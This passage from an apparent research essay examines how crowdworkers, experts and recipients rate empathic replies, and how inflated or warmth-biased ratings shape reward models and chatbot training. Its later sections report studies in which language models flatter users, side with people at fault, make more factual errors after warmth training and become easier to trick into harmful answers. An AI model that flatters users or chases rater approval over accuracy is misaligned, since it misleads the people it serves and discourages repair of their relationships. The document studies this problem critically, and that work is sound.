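Inexperience with the scale could also explain a shared upward shift in ratings. The original study had 1,449 annotators, and each reply received two to four ratings, so a typical annotator could have rated only one or two replies. Each recipient rated only one reply and may have started near the top of the scale without trying to look good.

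Omitaomu and colleagues found that outside raters' scores for conversations about news stories barely correlated with the partners' ratings of each other. The partners' ratings clustered towards the top of the scale. The partners had some reason to be polite, since the same people often met again, one pair as many as 11 times. But their ratings also correlated at 0.468 with how many pronouns the other person used, which the researchers connect with relating the story to one's own life. Scores given purely out of politeness wouldn't depend on pronoun use, so the partners seem to have been responding to something in the conversation that the outside raters' empathy scores mostly didn't reflect.

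In the label experiment behind the Perceived Empathy questions, an AI label lowered recipients' ratings. Politeness could explain this, because recipients don't need to spare a chatbot's feelings. But it can't explain why the AI's replies received higher ratings than the human ones under the same label, so these ratings, too, must partly reflect the wording.

### Which questions the crowd scored higher

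Kindness to the writer and careless answering could both explain the crowd's high scores, but they should produce different patterns across supportive and unsupportive items. Kindness should produce the same pattern as the intention heuristic.

| Explanation | Supportive items | Unsupportive items | Where the crowd should not score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or midpoint answers | Towards the middle | Towards the middle | Questions on which experts score above the midpoint, perhaps fluency and relevance |
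| Default agreement | Up | Up | Only where experts already score near the top |
| Intention heuristic | Up | Down | The three unsupportive items |
| Looking kind or sparing the writer | Up | Down | The three unsupportive items |
| Fear of rejection | Towards the expected answer | Towards the expected answer | Depends on what workers expect |

The three sub-components on which the crowd didn't score higher could be the three unsupportive items. If they are, the match would be hard to attribute to chance, since there are 1,330 ways to choose three questions from 21. It would be strong evidence against default agreement as the main cause, and evidence against random answering, unless the experts found these faults in most conversations.

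But until the exceptions are known, other patterns could also explain the count of 18. Random answering would produce it if the experts' averages were below the midpoint on those 18 questions. Experts might score ordinary people's attempts at comfort that low, though the increases would be small. Default agreement would produce the same count if the experts scored the other three questions very high.

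Advice allows another test, because it counts in a reply's favor under Perceived Empathy but as a fault under Lend an Ear. If crowdworkers are scoring generously, they should find more advice than the experts do in the Perceived Empathy replies and less in the Lend an Ear conversations. If they simply count more remarks as advice, they should find more in both. The comparison wouldn't be clean, because the conversations differ, but it requires only the direction of the difference between crowdworkers and experts in each paper, and the researchers must already have calculated both differences.

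Even a perfect match with the unsupportive items would have two possible explanations. A rater who thinks "you'll be fine" is a good reply because the friend means well will give the same scores on every question as one who thinks it's a poor reply but doesn't want to mark the friend down.

### Changing the audience

Researchers could tell those two raters apart by changing who sees the score and what it affects. They could randomly assign crowdworkers to groups that all rate the same conversations. One group would be told that nobody can link a score to the person who gave it, another that the writer will see the score, and a third that the score will determine the writer's bonus. Researchers could pay a fourth group in full before it starts. Whatever the groups are told would have to be true, or at least believable.

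If raters want to look kind to the researcher, anonymity should lower their scores on supportive items. If they want to spare the writer, scores should rise when the writer's bonus depends on them. Paying in advance should matter only to raters who fear having their work rejected. If none of these changes affected scores, the high scores would probably be sincere, and the intention heuristic or a broader idea of empathy would become a more likely explanation. Self-flattery would remain possible, because raters may score generously to feel generous even when nobody else sees their scores.

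*Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?* (Clifford and Jerit, 2015) tested four kinds of warning meant to make people take an online survey seriously. Three improved engagement, but there was some evidence that warnings also led to more socially desirable answers. A crowdworker who reads "we check your answers" may read the conversation more carefully but also worry more about seeming harsh. Using a timer to slow people down might avoid this, since it gives them no reason to think anyone will judge them.

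To test whether crowdworkers notice weaknesses that their scores don't reflect, researchers could have them rate each reply and then pay them a bonus for correctly predicting the experts' score. Someone who gives a 4 and predicts a 2 has presumably noticed a weakness. Lower predictions alone wouldn't show this, because workers might just assume that experts score strictly. The predictions would also have to follow the experts' ranking of the replies more closely than the workers' own ratings did.

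Antin and Shaw's method would work here too. Half of the raters would count how many of four neutral statements are true of a reply. The other half would do the same with a fifth statement added, that the reply dismissed the person's feelings. No rater would have to accuse the writer openly. But the method needs many raters. With 500 in each half, and neutral statements that are each true about half the time, the estimated share of raters who thought the reply was dismissive would still be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so researchers would have to pool the results over many replies.

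A bolder incentive would adapt the rating system in *Boomerang*, which gives highly rated workers early access to a requester's next tasks, so a requester who overrates a bad worker is likely to get that worker back. Researchers could tell empathy raters that they will later discuss a problem of their own with one of the supporters they scored highest. Raters would then have a good reason to be candid, but they might favor the person they would most like to talk to, who may not have written the most empathic reply.

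## Whether expert ratings are the right standard

If a crowdworker scores a reply 4 and an expert scores it 2, we can't tell from the scores alone which of them is wrong. Empathy has no reference measure that would settle the disagreement, as a known weight would for two bathroom scales. Researchers can compare ratings with a written definition of good support, with how the recipient felt, or with how the recipient was doing some weeks later. Expert ratings might match one of these standards well and another badly.

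### The case for experts

Experts can justify a low score by pointing to what the words say or leave out, so anyone can check it against the text. That isn't possible when a crowdworker gives a high score because the writer sounds kind.

Experts also tend to be more consistent. On soothing, Chi and colleagues' two trained raters agreed at 0.80 and two lay raters at 0.27. Inconsistency limits accuracy because, in the standard theory of test scores, a rater's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two such raters. If we treat both figures as correlations, that limit is 0.89 for the trained raters and 0.52 for the lay ones.

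There is some evidence that the wording experts reward comforts people, which would be the strongest argument for their criteria. High and Dillard (2012) pooled 23 studies of person-centred messages, the kind that acknowledge someone's feelings and help them talk. More person-centred messages did better on measures of actual effectiveness, such as whether the recipient felt better, but the link was stronger for perceived effectiveness, which is how helpful people judge a message to be. The link with outcomes was weaker in studies that used confederates, people the researchers had told to play a part in the conversation.

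Some of the support for the experts' criteria comes from the opinions of messages given by people who are mostly not experts. Researchers can't consistently use those opinions to validate the criteria and also dismiss lay opinion as unreliable. It seems more likely that laypeople and experts prefer much the same things when messages differ greatly.

High and Dillard also concluded that researchers need to define and test the differences between the scale's nine levels more precisely. So the evidence supports rating "Of course you're terrified" above "Stop working yourself up" much more firmly than it supports giving a middling reply a 2 rather than a 3. Rating the 200 conversations in the study by Kumar and colleagues mostly required the second kind of judgment.

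### Agreement and a shared outlook

Experts may agree because they learned the same rules. Suppose a rater's score has three independent parts: how much the reply would benefit the recipient, an outlook the rater shares with colleagues, and random error specific to that rater. The first two parts both make colleagues' scores agree, so experts could agree closely even if their scores were a poor measure of benefit.

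If the three parts account for shares B, S and N of the variance in the scores, the correlation between two raters is B + S, and one rater's correlation with benefit is √B. The table shows invented cases, with the experts' agreement set at 0.58 to match the main study.

| Raters | B | S | N | Agreement between two raters | One rater's correlation with benefit | Same, for the average of three raters |
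|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with no shared outlook | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Experts with a strong shared outlook | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Crowdworkers with no shared outlook | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The experts in the middle row agree with each other almost twice as closely as the crowdworkers do, but the crowdworkers' average rating correlates more than twice as strongly with benefit. This can happen because averaging removes noise in individual ratings but not the effect of an outlook the raters share. Crowdworkers can also share an outlook, such as the belief that good intentions are what count, so the table doesn't favour either group. But a high kappa between three communication scholars doesn't show which group is right.

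Experts from different schools disagree about what deserves credit. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, note that client-centred and psychoanalytic therapists have typically distinguished sharply between empathy and sympathy, and that therapists such as Carl Rogers disdained sympathy. Under EPITOME, "I feel really sad for you" gets the top mark for emotional reactions. A strict follower of Rogers might call that sympathy and give it very little credit.

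### The case for recipients

An empathic reply is meant to make the recipient feel understood, and only the recipient knows whether it did. If experts admire a reply but the person who receives it finds it cold, it has failed. Psychotherapy researchers have compared these points of view for decades, because they can ask the client, the therapist and an outside observer about the same therapy and then see which clients improve.

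*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Ratings of the therapist's empathy correlated with the outcome of therapy at 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). If half of all clients improved and half had a therapist with an above-average empathy score, a correlation of that size would mean that 64% of the clients with higher-scoring therapists improved, compared with 36% of the others.

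Clients' ratings predicted outcomes best, according to a summary of that meta-analysis on the website Mad in America. The 2011 edition, by Elliott and colleagues, covered 59 samples and found an overall correlation of 0.31. It also gave a separate figure for each point of view.

| Source of the empathy score | Correlation with outcome, 2011 | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.32 | 38 |
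| Observer | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist, rating their own empathy | 0.20 | 11 |
| Accuracy of the therapist's guesses about the client | 0.08 | 5 |

The accuracy score came from asking therapists to predict how clients would describe themselves. Its correlation with outcome was not distinguishable from zero.

The difference between clients and observers was not statistically significant. The observers also heard much less of the therapy. They were typically trained raters who listened to two to five minutes of a recorded session, while the clients had sat through the whole therapy. A correlation of 0.25 from a few minutes of tape is respectable for trained outsiders. The groups often answered different questionnaires as well, which may explain some of the gap. *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)* introduces a single-question scale for patients, practitioners and observers, partly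 because existing measures are hard to compare across groups.

The contrast is sharper in cancer care. According to *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients rated their doctors' empathy at an average of 85 out of 100, while the doctors rated their own at 62. The ratings correlated at only 0.12. Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious after the consultation, more satisfied and in better emotional health, but the doctors' ratings predicted none of these. The doctors were judging their own conduct, though, so this is evidence against self-assessment but little evidence about the ratings of trained outsiders.

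Recipients may also differ in what works for them. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* examines the working relationship between therapist and client, called the alliance, which overlaps with empathy. Therapists whose clients generally reported a strong alliance did not have better results overall. Instead, the part of the rating that was particular to each client predicted that client's outcome. This could mean that the fit between two people matters, or that clients who view their therapist favorably tend to recover anyway. If fit matters, no single score from an outside rater can be right for every recipient.

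### Two problems with recipient ratings

Clients in these studies often rated both the therapist's empathy and their own progress. Someone who is pleased with their treatment may rate both highly, so the two scores can correlate even if empathy had no effect. In 2011, Elliott and colleagues counted client satisfaction as an outcome and noted that it begins to overlap with empathy.

*Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, which also covers face-to-face visits, suggests how much the choice of outcome matters. It compares patients who gave their GP an empathy score in the top third with those who gave one in the bottom third. In face-to-face visits, the top group had 36 times the odds of being satisfied but only 6 times the odds of enablement, which means feeling better able to understand and cope with their health. On the telephone, the figures were 20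 and 6. Empathy ratings evidently reflect a good deal of general satisfaction. Patients reported enablement too, so even the 6 may be too high.

A recipient who answers honestly can still be wrong about what will help. Suppose someone is furious with their manager, and a friend replies that the manager clearly has no respect for them. They feel completely understood, rate the reply 7 out of 7 and resign that night. They may later wish the friend had asked a question instead. Endorsing one side of a story is the behaviour that Chi and colleagues' lay raters most often failed to mark, and a recipient who wants an ally has even less reason to object to it.

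### Using a skill and helping someone

Expert ratings face a similar objection, because a reply can follow experts' advice and still not help. Counselling courses widely teach students to reflect the client's feelings or experience back in words. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found almost no relation between these reflections and any measure of effectiveness. The largest overall correlation was 0.02. For outcomes after therapy it was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.13.

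The empathy ratings in Lend an Ear include "demonstrating understanding," which covers paraphrasing. A rater can correctly find a lot of paraphrasing in a conversation that didn't help the other person.

Elliott and colleagues give an example from a therapy transcript. The therapist guessed why the client felt like a failure. The client sighed, was silent for almost nine seconds and then said no. A count of reflections would include this guess even though the client rejected it. Elliott and colleagues argue that timing, delivery and the therapist's willingness to correct a wrong guess make the difference, and that the existing studies didn't measure how well therapists did these things.

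Reflections may still be useful despite this result. Therapists may use more of them with clients who are struggling, which would hide a real benefit. Many of the studies were also about motivational interviewing for substance misuse, which is very different from comforting a friend. The result doesn't contradict the 2018 meta-analysis, which pooled ratings of therapists' overall empathy. In the research High and Dillard reviewed, person-centredness is a quality of the whole message, so a message full of clumsy paraphrase might not score well on it.

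*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* also found no meaningful association between how patients fared and how closely therapists followed the method or how competently they used it. That study isn't about empathy, but it is a reason not to assume that a skill helped because it was used correctly.

### Laypeople in place of patients

Recipients know how they felt, but a crowdworker reading a stranger's conversation is not the recipient. Using lay ratings as the standard also requires assuming that laypeople react roughly as the recipient did because they lack professional habits.

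Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) made this assumption deliberately in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*. They wanted a dataset that would show whether a patient's question to a doctor calls for empathy before anyone writes an answer. A question about routine health management might need only facts, while a mother's question about her child's symptoms might need warmth too. The researchers chose annotators without clinical training because the patient is the one who will perceive the empathy in the answer. They also cite research finding that clinicians missed 70% to 90% of patients' openings for an empathic response.

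Because empathy is so subjective, they chose to recruit a computer science graduate and a linguistics graduate instead of crowdworkers, and paid each $360 for about a month's work. The annotators practised on 200 questions in three rounds, meeting after each to sort out misunderstandings, and then separately labelled 1,296 more. Their kappa was 0.52 on whether a question called for an emotional reaction and 0.40 on whether it called for an interpretation, meaning an acknowledgement of the patient's feelings or circumstances. They disagreed about interpretation in 31% of cases.

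If clinicians overlook distress because they are busy working out a diagnosis, that is a good reason to avoid clinicians, but a weaker reason to trust two graduates, because they hadn't written the questions and weren't ill or waiting for the answer. The practice rounds also taught the graduates to apply the researchers' framework in the same way, which makes the labels more consistent but less like a patient's first reaction. Randhawa and colleagues suggest using clinicians and a more culturally diverse set of annotators in future.

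Evidence on whether third parties can stand in for recipients is mixed. In the Perceived Empathy data, crowdworkers agreed with recipients better than experts did, but still not well. In the conversations about news stories, outside raters' judgments barely tracked the partners' perceptions. Lay ratings are therefore a poor substitute for recipients' own ratings when the recipients are available to ask.

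### Users and therapists reading the same answers

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) had laypeople and professionals rate the same answers. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer mental health questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 Prolific users and 23 licensed therapists each rated the answers to three questions on a five-point scale. Nobody told the raters beforehand that a language model had written some of the answers.

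Users received $10 for about 15 minutes, while the therapists, who would usually be paid more, received a chance to win one $100 gift card.

Both groups scored the models' answers higher than the therapists' for clarity, answering the question, encouragement, respect and overall appeal. The therapists who rated the answers also found the models' more professionally acceptable. If experts simply favoured the way their own profession writes, these raters should have preferred their colleagues' answers.

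The statistical evidence from the therapists is weaker than that from the users. All 18 of the therapists' comparisons (six questions for each of three models) favour the model at the usual 5% threshold, but only three, all for Gemini, pass the threshold of 0.001 that Wang and colleagues use as a strict correction. They reasonably call that threshold overly conservative, since the ordinary correction for 18 tests gives a threshold of about 0.0028, which eight comparisons pass. All 15 of the users' comparisons easily pass either threshold. Much of this difference comes from the sizes of the two groups, so it doesn't show that the therapists' preference was weaker.

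The groups may have disagreed about which model was best. The therapists' clearest results were for Gemini, while users who had never been in therapy rated Gemini's answers less favourably than ChatGPT's. With 23 therapists, this apparent disagreement could easily be due to chance.

Neither group trusted chatbots as much as its ratings would suggest. About three quarters of the users would rather ask a human therapist a mental health question, and 70% of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions.

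The agreement between the groups suggests that the experts weren't favouring their own profession, but both groups may have been responding to the same superficial qualities. A randomly chosen ChatGPT answer was longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time. The therapists' answers were easier to read by a standard formula, yet both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, which suggests that a good overall impression of those answers raised their clarity scores. Wang and colleagues warn that poorly rated answers may still have more therapeutic value than better-rated ones.

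The study also can't show whether users rate more generously than therapists, because Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer within each group and didn't test one group's scores against the other's. The therapists' ratings covered 69 pairs of answers at most, too few to compare the groups reply by reply. The study does show that trained and untrained readers can agree on which answers they prefer when the answers differ greatly.

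### Choosing the standard by purpose

The right standard depends on what the score is for. When researchers want to know whether a reply made someone feel supported, they should ask that person, preferably in private so that politeness affects the answer less. Six of the Perceived Empathy questions cover this, and the experts' weak agreement with recipients counts against using expert ratings as the standard for those questions. If the recipients can't be reached, researchers should first check, on a sample of replies that recipients have rated, which outside raters come closest to the recipients' ratings.

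Trained raters with a written definition are the better standard when the score is for a skill, such as asking a specific question or paraphrasing what someone said. A recipient can feel comforted without noticing whether anyone paraphrased. Most of the questions in Lend an Ear are about skills like these, so when the crowd disagrees with the experts there, it is better evidence that the crowd is wrong. But the definition should take precedence when an expert's rating conflicts with it. The freelancer who counted "I reconnected with an old friend" as a strong interpretation was arguably following EPITOME more closely than the professors were.

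When the aim is later benefit, a recipient's immediate reaction and an expert's judgement are both insufficient. Researchers need to vary the wording at random and later measure outcomes such as distress or sleep, rather than opinions of the reply. *Explaining the Durable Effects of Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Communication* describes an experiment along these lines, in which researchers varied how person-centred the support was in 255 laboratory conversations and followed up three weeks later. They considered the benefits of person-centred messages documented, but how the effects last unclear. Expert or lay ratings could replace such follow-ups once researchers have shown that the ratings predict the results.

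## What the distortions do to human-feedback datasets

Developers collect annotators' scores and preferences in human-feedback datasets, which they use to train or evaluate language models. The harm a distorted rating does depends on how they use the data. They may use the scores directly to discard poor replies or compare chatbots. They may train a classifier to predict how annotators would score new replies. Or they may ask annotators which of two replies is better and train a reward model on those choices. The reward model scores a chatbot's outputs, and training then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores.

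An annotator who adds a point to every reply's score can push some replies over a cut-off they should have missed, but this doesn't change which of two replies scores higher. Giving extra credit only to warm replies distorts those comparisons as well as the cut-off.

### Fixed cut-offs

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot only on good replies, and from a set of 100 keeps those that score at least 4 out of 5. Suppose also that crowdworkers add a point to every score below 5.

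| Deserved score | Number of replies | Crowd's score | Passes the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 35 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

With the inflated scores, 60 replies pass, and their deserved scores average only 3.5. If the crowd had given the deserved scores, 25 would have passed, with an average of 4.2. More than half of the examples of good support the chatbot learns from are therefore middling replies.

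If the developer instead kept the top quarter, they would select exactly the 25 replies that deserved a 4 or a 5, because these crowdworkers rated too generously but kept the replies in order. Real crowdworkers would probably order replies less accurately. On several questions in the study by Kumar and colleagues, their agreement with experts was too low for inflation alone to be a likely explanation.

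Keeping the top quarter also doesn't help a developer who wants only the best replies, because the crowd gave a 5 to both the 20 good replies and the 5 excellent ones. The same problem affects evaluations. If one chatbot's replies all deserve a 4 and another's all deserve a 5, the crowd gives both an average of 5. This matters more as chatbots improve, because more of their replies fall near the top of the scale.

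### Labels that became a reward

Annotators' judgments can shape a model, as EPITOME's ratings show. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on their eight freelancers' labels for 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, and it learned to mark each kind of empathy as absent, weak or strong.

The freelancers rarely rated an interpretation as weak. Of the Reddit replies in which they found one, they rated 1,321 (92%) strong and only 115 weak. The experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues gave the strong rating far less often. A classifier that uses the freelancers' labels is trained on many examples of supposedly strong understanding and few of the weak kind, such as "I understand how you feel."

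Training on thousands of labels, like averaging them, cancels out individual errors but not a habit that the annotators share. Accuracy tests don't reveal that habit if the same people labeled the test data. On TalkLife, the other forum in the dataset, the classifier matched the freelancers' interpretation labels 87.5% of the time. A classifier that always answered "absent" would have matched about 78% of the time, because the freelancers gave most replies that label.

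Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, then built the classifier into a system called PARTNER, which rewrites a supporter's reply to make it more empathic. PARTNER was based on GPT-2 and is far behind current language models, but the route from rating to reward is easy to follow:

1. PARTNER reads the post and part of the reply, chooses where to insert or replace a sentence, and writes one. It can also leave the reply alone.
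2. The classifier scores the old and new replies from 0 to 6, adding up the marks for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations.
3. PARTNER receives the new score minus the old one as its empathy reward.
4. Training makes edits that earned more reward than usual more likely, and edits that earned less reward less likely.

The researchers also rewarded fluency, coherence and a close fit to the person's post. Otherwise, the system might have learned to add the same sympathetic sentence to every reply.

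The researchers also used the classifier to find empathic sentences in good replies. They deleted those sentences and first trained PARTNER to put them back. By the classifier's scores, the finished system raised empathy by 1.64 points on average, compared with 1.21 for the best competing system and 0.75 for a version of PARTNER given only that first training. Those gains show that the training worked, but not that the classifier measured empathy correctly.

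If the classifier scored every reply a point too high, the reward wouldn't change, because the extra point would cancel out in the subtraction. But if the classifier had learned to overvalue a particular kind of sentence, such as one in which supporters talk about their own lives, training would have rewarded PARTNER for adding such sentences.

One of the published rewrites shows how a sympathetic addition can go wrong. Someone had written that they overthought everything their friends said, took criticism too personally and were sick of being paranoid. PARTNER added a sentence beginning "It's hard when you're with such people", which shifts the blame to the friends, although the person had blamed their own reactions. The paper doesn't give the classifier's score for this rewrite, so the mistake may have come from the small language model rather than the reward.

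In a more independent test, six graduate students in clinical psychology judged PARTNER's rewrites more empathic than those of every competing system, which suggests that the freelancers' labels pushed PARTNER in roughly the right direction. But the students preferred experts' rewrites to PARTNER's about 80% to 90% of the time. Six clinical psychology graduate students had also written the expert rewrites. If they were the same six, some of them may have been judging their own work.

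Sharma and colleagues didn't train a second version of PARTNER on expert labels, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap came from the ratings. PARTNER is also a fairly favourable case, because EPITOME's ratings were closer to experts' than the other datasets' ratings were.

### Choosing between two replies

Developers often avoid numerical scores and ask annotators to choose the better of two replies. They usually assume that the choices follow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have underlying scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

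P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

When two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores across many pairs of replies until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

When an annotator chooses between two replies, only the difference between their scores matters. A lenient annotator who adds the same amount c to both scores still makes the same choice, because (s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) = s(A) − s(B). An annotator who wants to be kind to both writers can't express that, because they have to choose one reply over the other.

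Extra credit for a warm tone doesn't cancel out. Suppose someone writes that their manager humiliated them in front of the whole team. Reply A asks, a little stiffly, which part stung most. Reply B is affectionate and says the team is lucky to have them, but never mentions the humiliation. In this example, A has a quality of 3 and a warmth of 1, while B has a quality of 2 and a warmth of 4. Quality already includes whatever warmth the person needs, so any further credit for warmth is a distortion.

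If annotators judge by quality alone, B is one point behind and wins 27% of the time. If they also add half a point for each point of warmth, A scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and B scores 2 + 2 = 4. B is then half a point ahead and wins 62% of the time, although it is still the worse reply.

Random answers pull either percentage towards 50%. If a share r of the choices is random and B would otherwise win with probability p, B wins with probability (1 − r) × p + r × 0.5.

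| Share of random choices | B wins, no warmth bonus | B wins, with warmth bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% |
| 20% | 32% | 60% |
| 50% | 38% | 56% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

With 20% random choices and no bonus, the reward model would estimate A's lead at 0.78 points instead of 1. A, the better reply, would still rank first, and collecting more comparisons would make the estimate steadier.

Adding annotators would make the warmth bonus more damaging. If each of eleven independent annotators has a 62% chance of preferring B, B wins a majority vote about 80% of the time, compared with about 5% without the bonus. A developer who saw that 80% might take it as strong evidence that B is better.

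A reward model that fits these choices accurately learns the bonus for warmth along with the quality. Adding two points of warmth then raises the reward as much as adding one point of quality. Adding endearments is probably easier for a chatbot than working out what a stranger is afraid of, so training could make its replies warmer much faster than it makes them more perceptive.

The half-point bonus is invented, and a smaller one might do little harm, because B overtakes A only if each point of warmth adds more than a third of a point. The proposed causes of empathy inflation would affect this comparison differently. Pure leniency would cancel out because it raises both scores equally. Judging by intention could create a bonus if the warmer writer seems to have better intentions. Inattention would mostly add noise, but it would also create a bonus if hurried annotators chose whichever reply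 sounded nicer at a glance.

### Emotional validation in preference datasets

Existing preference data seem to favor emotionally validating replies, an advantage that may or may not be deserved. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a benchmark for social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's flattering view of themselves. It also compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

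About two thirds of the requests behind these preferences came from PRISM, a dataset for which paid annotators recruited on Prolific rated replies in their own chats rather than in strangers' conversations. Another 99 requests came from UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the judgments.

The extra validation also isn't necessarily a fault, since people who ask for advice about a painful problem may need some. *FIGS* (2026), a later evaluation of sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, criticises the benchmark for counting any acknowledgement of feelings as validation, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. By that measure, a counsellor who says "that sounds painful" before disagreeing with a client looks more sycophantic than one who just disagrees. Most replies written to score as low as possible on the benchmark failed *FIGS*'s test of whether validation was appropriate.

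*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the language models scoring the replies sometimes counted sympathy for another person in the story as validation of the user. The researchers found this mistake in human replies from the benchmark, so it is unclear whether it affected the comparison of preferred and rejected replies.

The benchmark found no significant difference for accepting the user's framing, which is mildly reassuring because this is closer to harmful agreement than acknowledging feelings is. But if annotators often miss endorsement, as Chi and colleagues found with lay raters, their choices also do little to train a reward model to penalise it.

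### Users who like being told they are right

Users do reward AI models for siding with them in their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. In the other two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply.

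In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the source. Yet those who chatted with the sycophantic model became about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person in it. After a sycophantic reply, 50% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% after a critical one.

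A reward model trained on such ratings would presumably favour the reply that made an apology less likely. Cheng and colleagues didn't train one, but they argue that optimising for users' satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their measurements of 11 existing models support part of that claim. On average, these models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In one set of Reddit disputes, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only disputes in which the community blamed the poster.

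One of the experiments varied agreement and tone separately. The 804 participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the imagined user's behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant main effect on quality ratings, trust or willingness to return. This is evidence that people don't simply rate warm replies higher, at least in disputes about who was right, and it suggests that higher ratings for agreement are the greater danger.

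The experiment doesn't rule out a small bonus for warmth. Its estimate of how much sycophancy raised quality ratings had a margin of error of about a third of a point. If the estimate for style was about as imprecise, a bonus of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues also compared praise only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral condition partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The ratings therefore don't show how much people prefer flattery to a kind reply that takes no side.

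None of these participants was in quite the same position as an annotator. Those in the live chat were judging advice about their own lives, and a person who has just learned that they behaved badly has a reason to dislike the reply. The others judged the advice by imagining they were the user. A crowdworker rating a reply about a stranger's quarrel has less reason to mind criticism, so the preference for agreement might be weaker. But it might be just as strong if the crowdworker tries to imagine what the stranger would like to hear.

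### Warmth training without human scores

Training a model to be warmer might make it less accurate, even if no annotator ever preferred a wrong answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites through supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward model.

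The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points after accounting for differences between models and tasks. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tasks (4.9 to 8.6 points). The 7.4-point average better summarizes the effect on a typical question.

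The gap grew in conversations where empathy matters. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, so the damage probably didn't come from fine-tuning in general. Shorter replies explained little of it. The warm models hadn't simply become less capable, either. All but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

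This experiment makes a bonus for warmth look more dangerous, because rewarding a tone may also change the content. But the models learned from rewrites, not scores. Ibrahim and colleagues mention raters who reward warmth over correctness only as one possible reason why the two conflict. Another is that the training data contains many human conversations in which people are evasive to be kind.

How much warmth training reduces safety may also depend on the examples. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, and they asked whether the cause was empathy itself or how researchers construct the data. In many warm examples, a pleasant user gets a pleasant answer, which could teach a model that warmth means going along with the user. Cheung and Yang therefore rewrote the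 users to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. They report that this improved safety, which suggests that the examples caused at least part of the problem.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If biased preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested whether each copy changed correct answers under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or showed social sycophancy on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

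Preference training added little to the models' sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning alone, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
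| Changing correct answers | 59% to 78% | 51% to 61% | 45% to 64% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71% to 72% | 80% to 92% | 82% to 92% |
| Social sycophancy | 41% to 53% | 75% to 84% | 74% to 88% |

(Each range covers the three models.)

The largest increase was in social sycophancy, and it came during supervised fine-tuning. Part of it may be harmless, because the benchmark counts polite acknowledgement as validation, and a model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation is unlikely to acknowledge anyone's feelings. The same models became less likely to abandon a correct answer during that stage, so fine-tuning didn't make them more sycophantic in every way.

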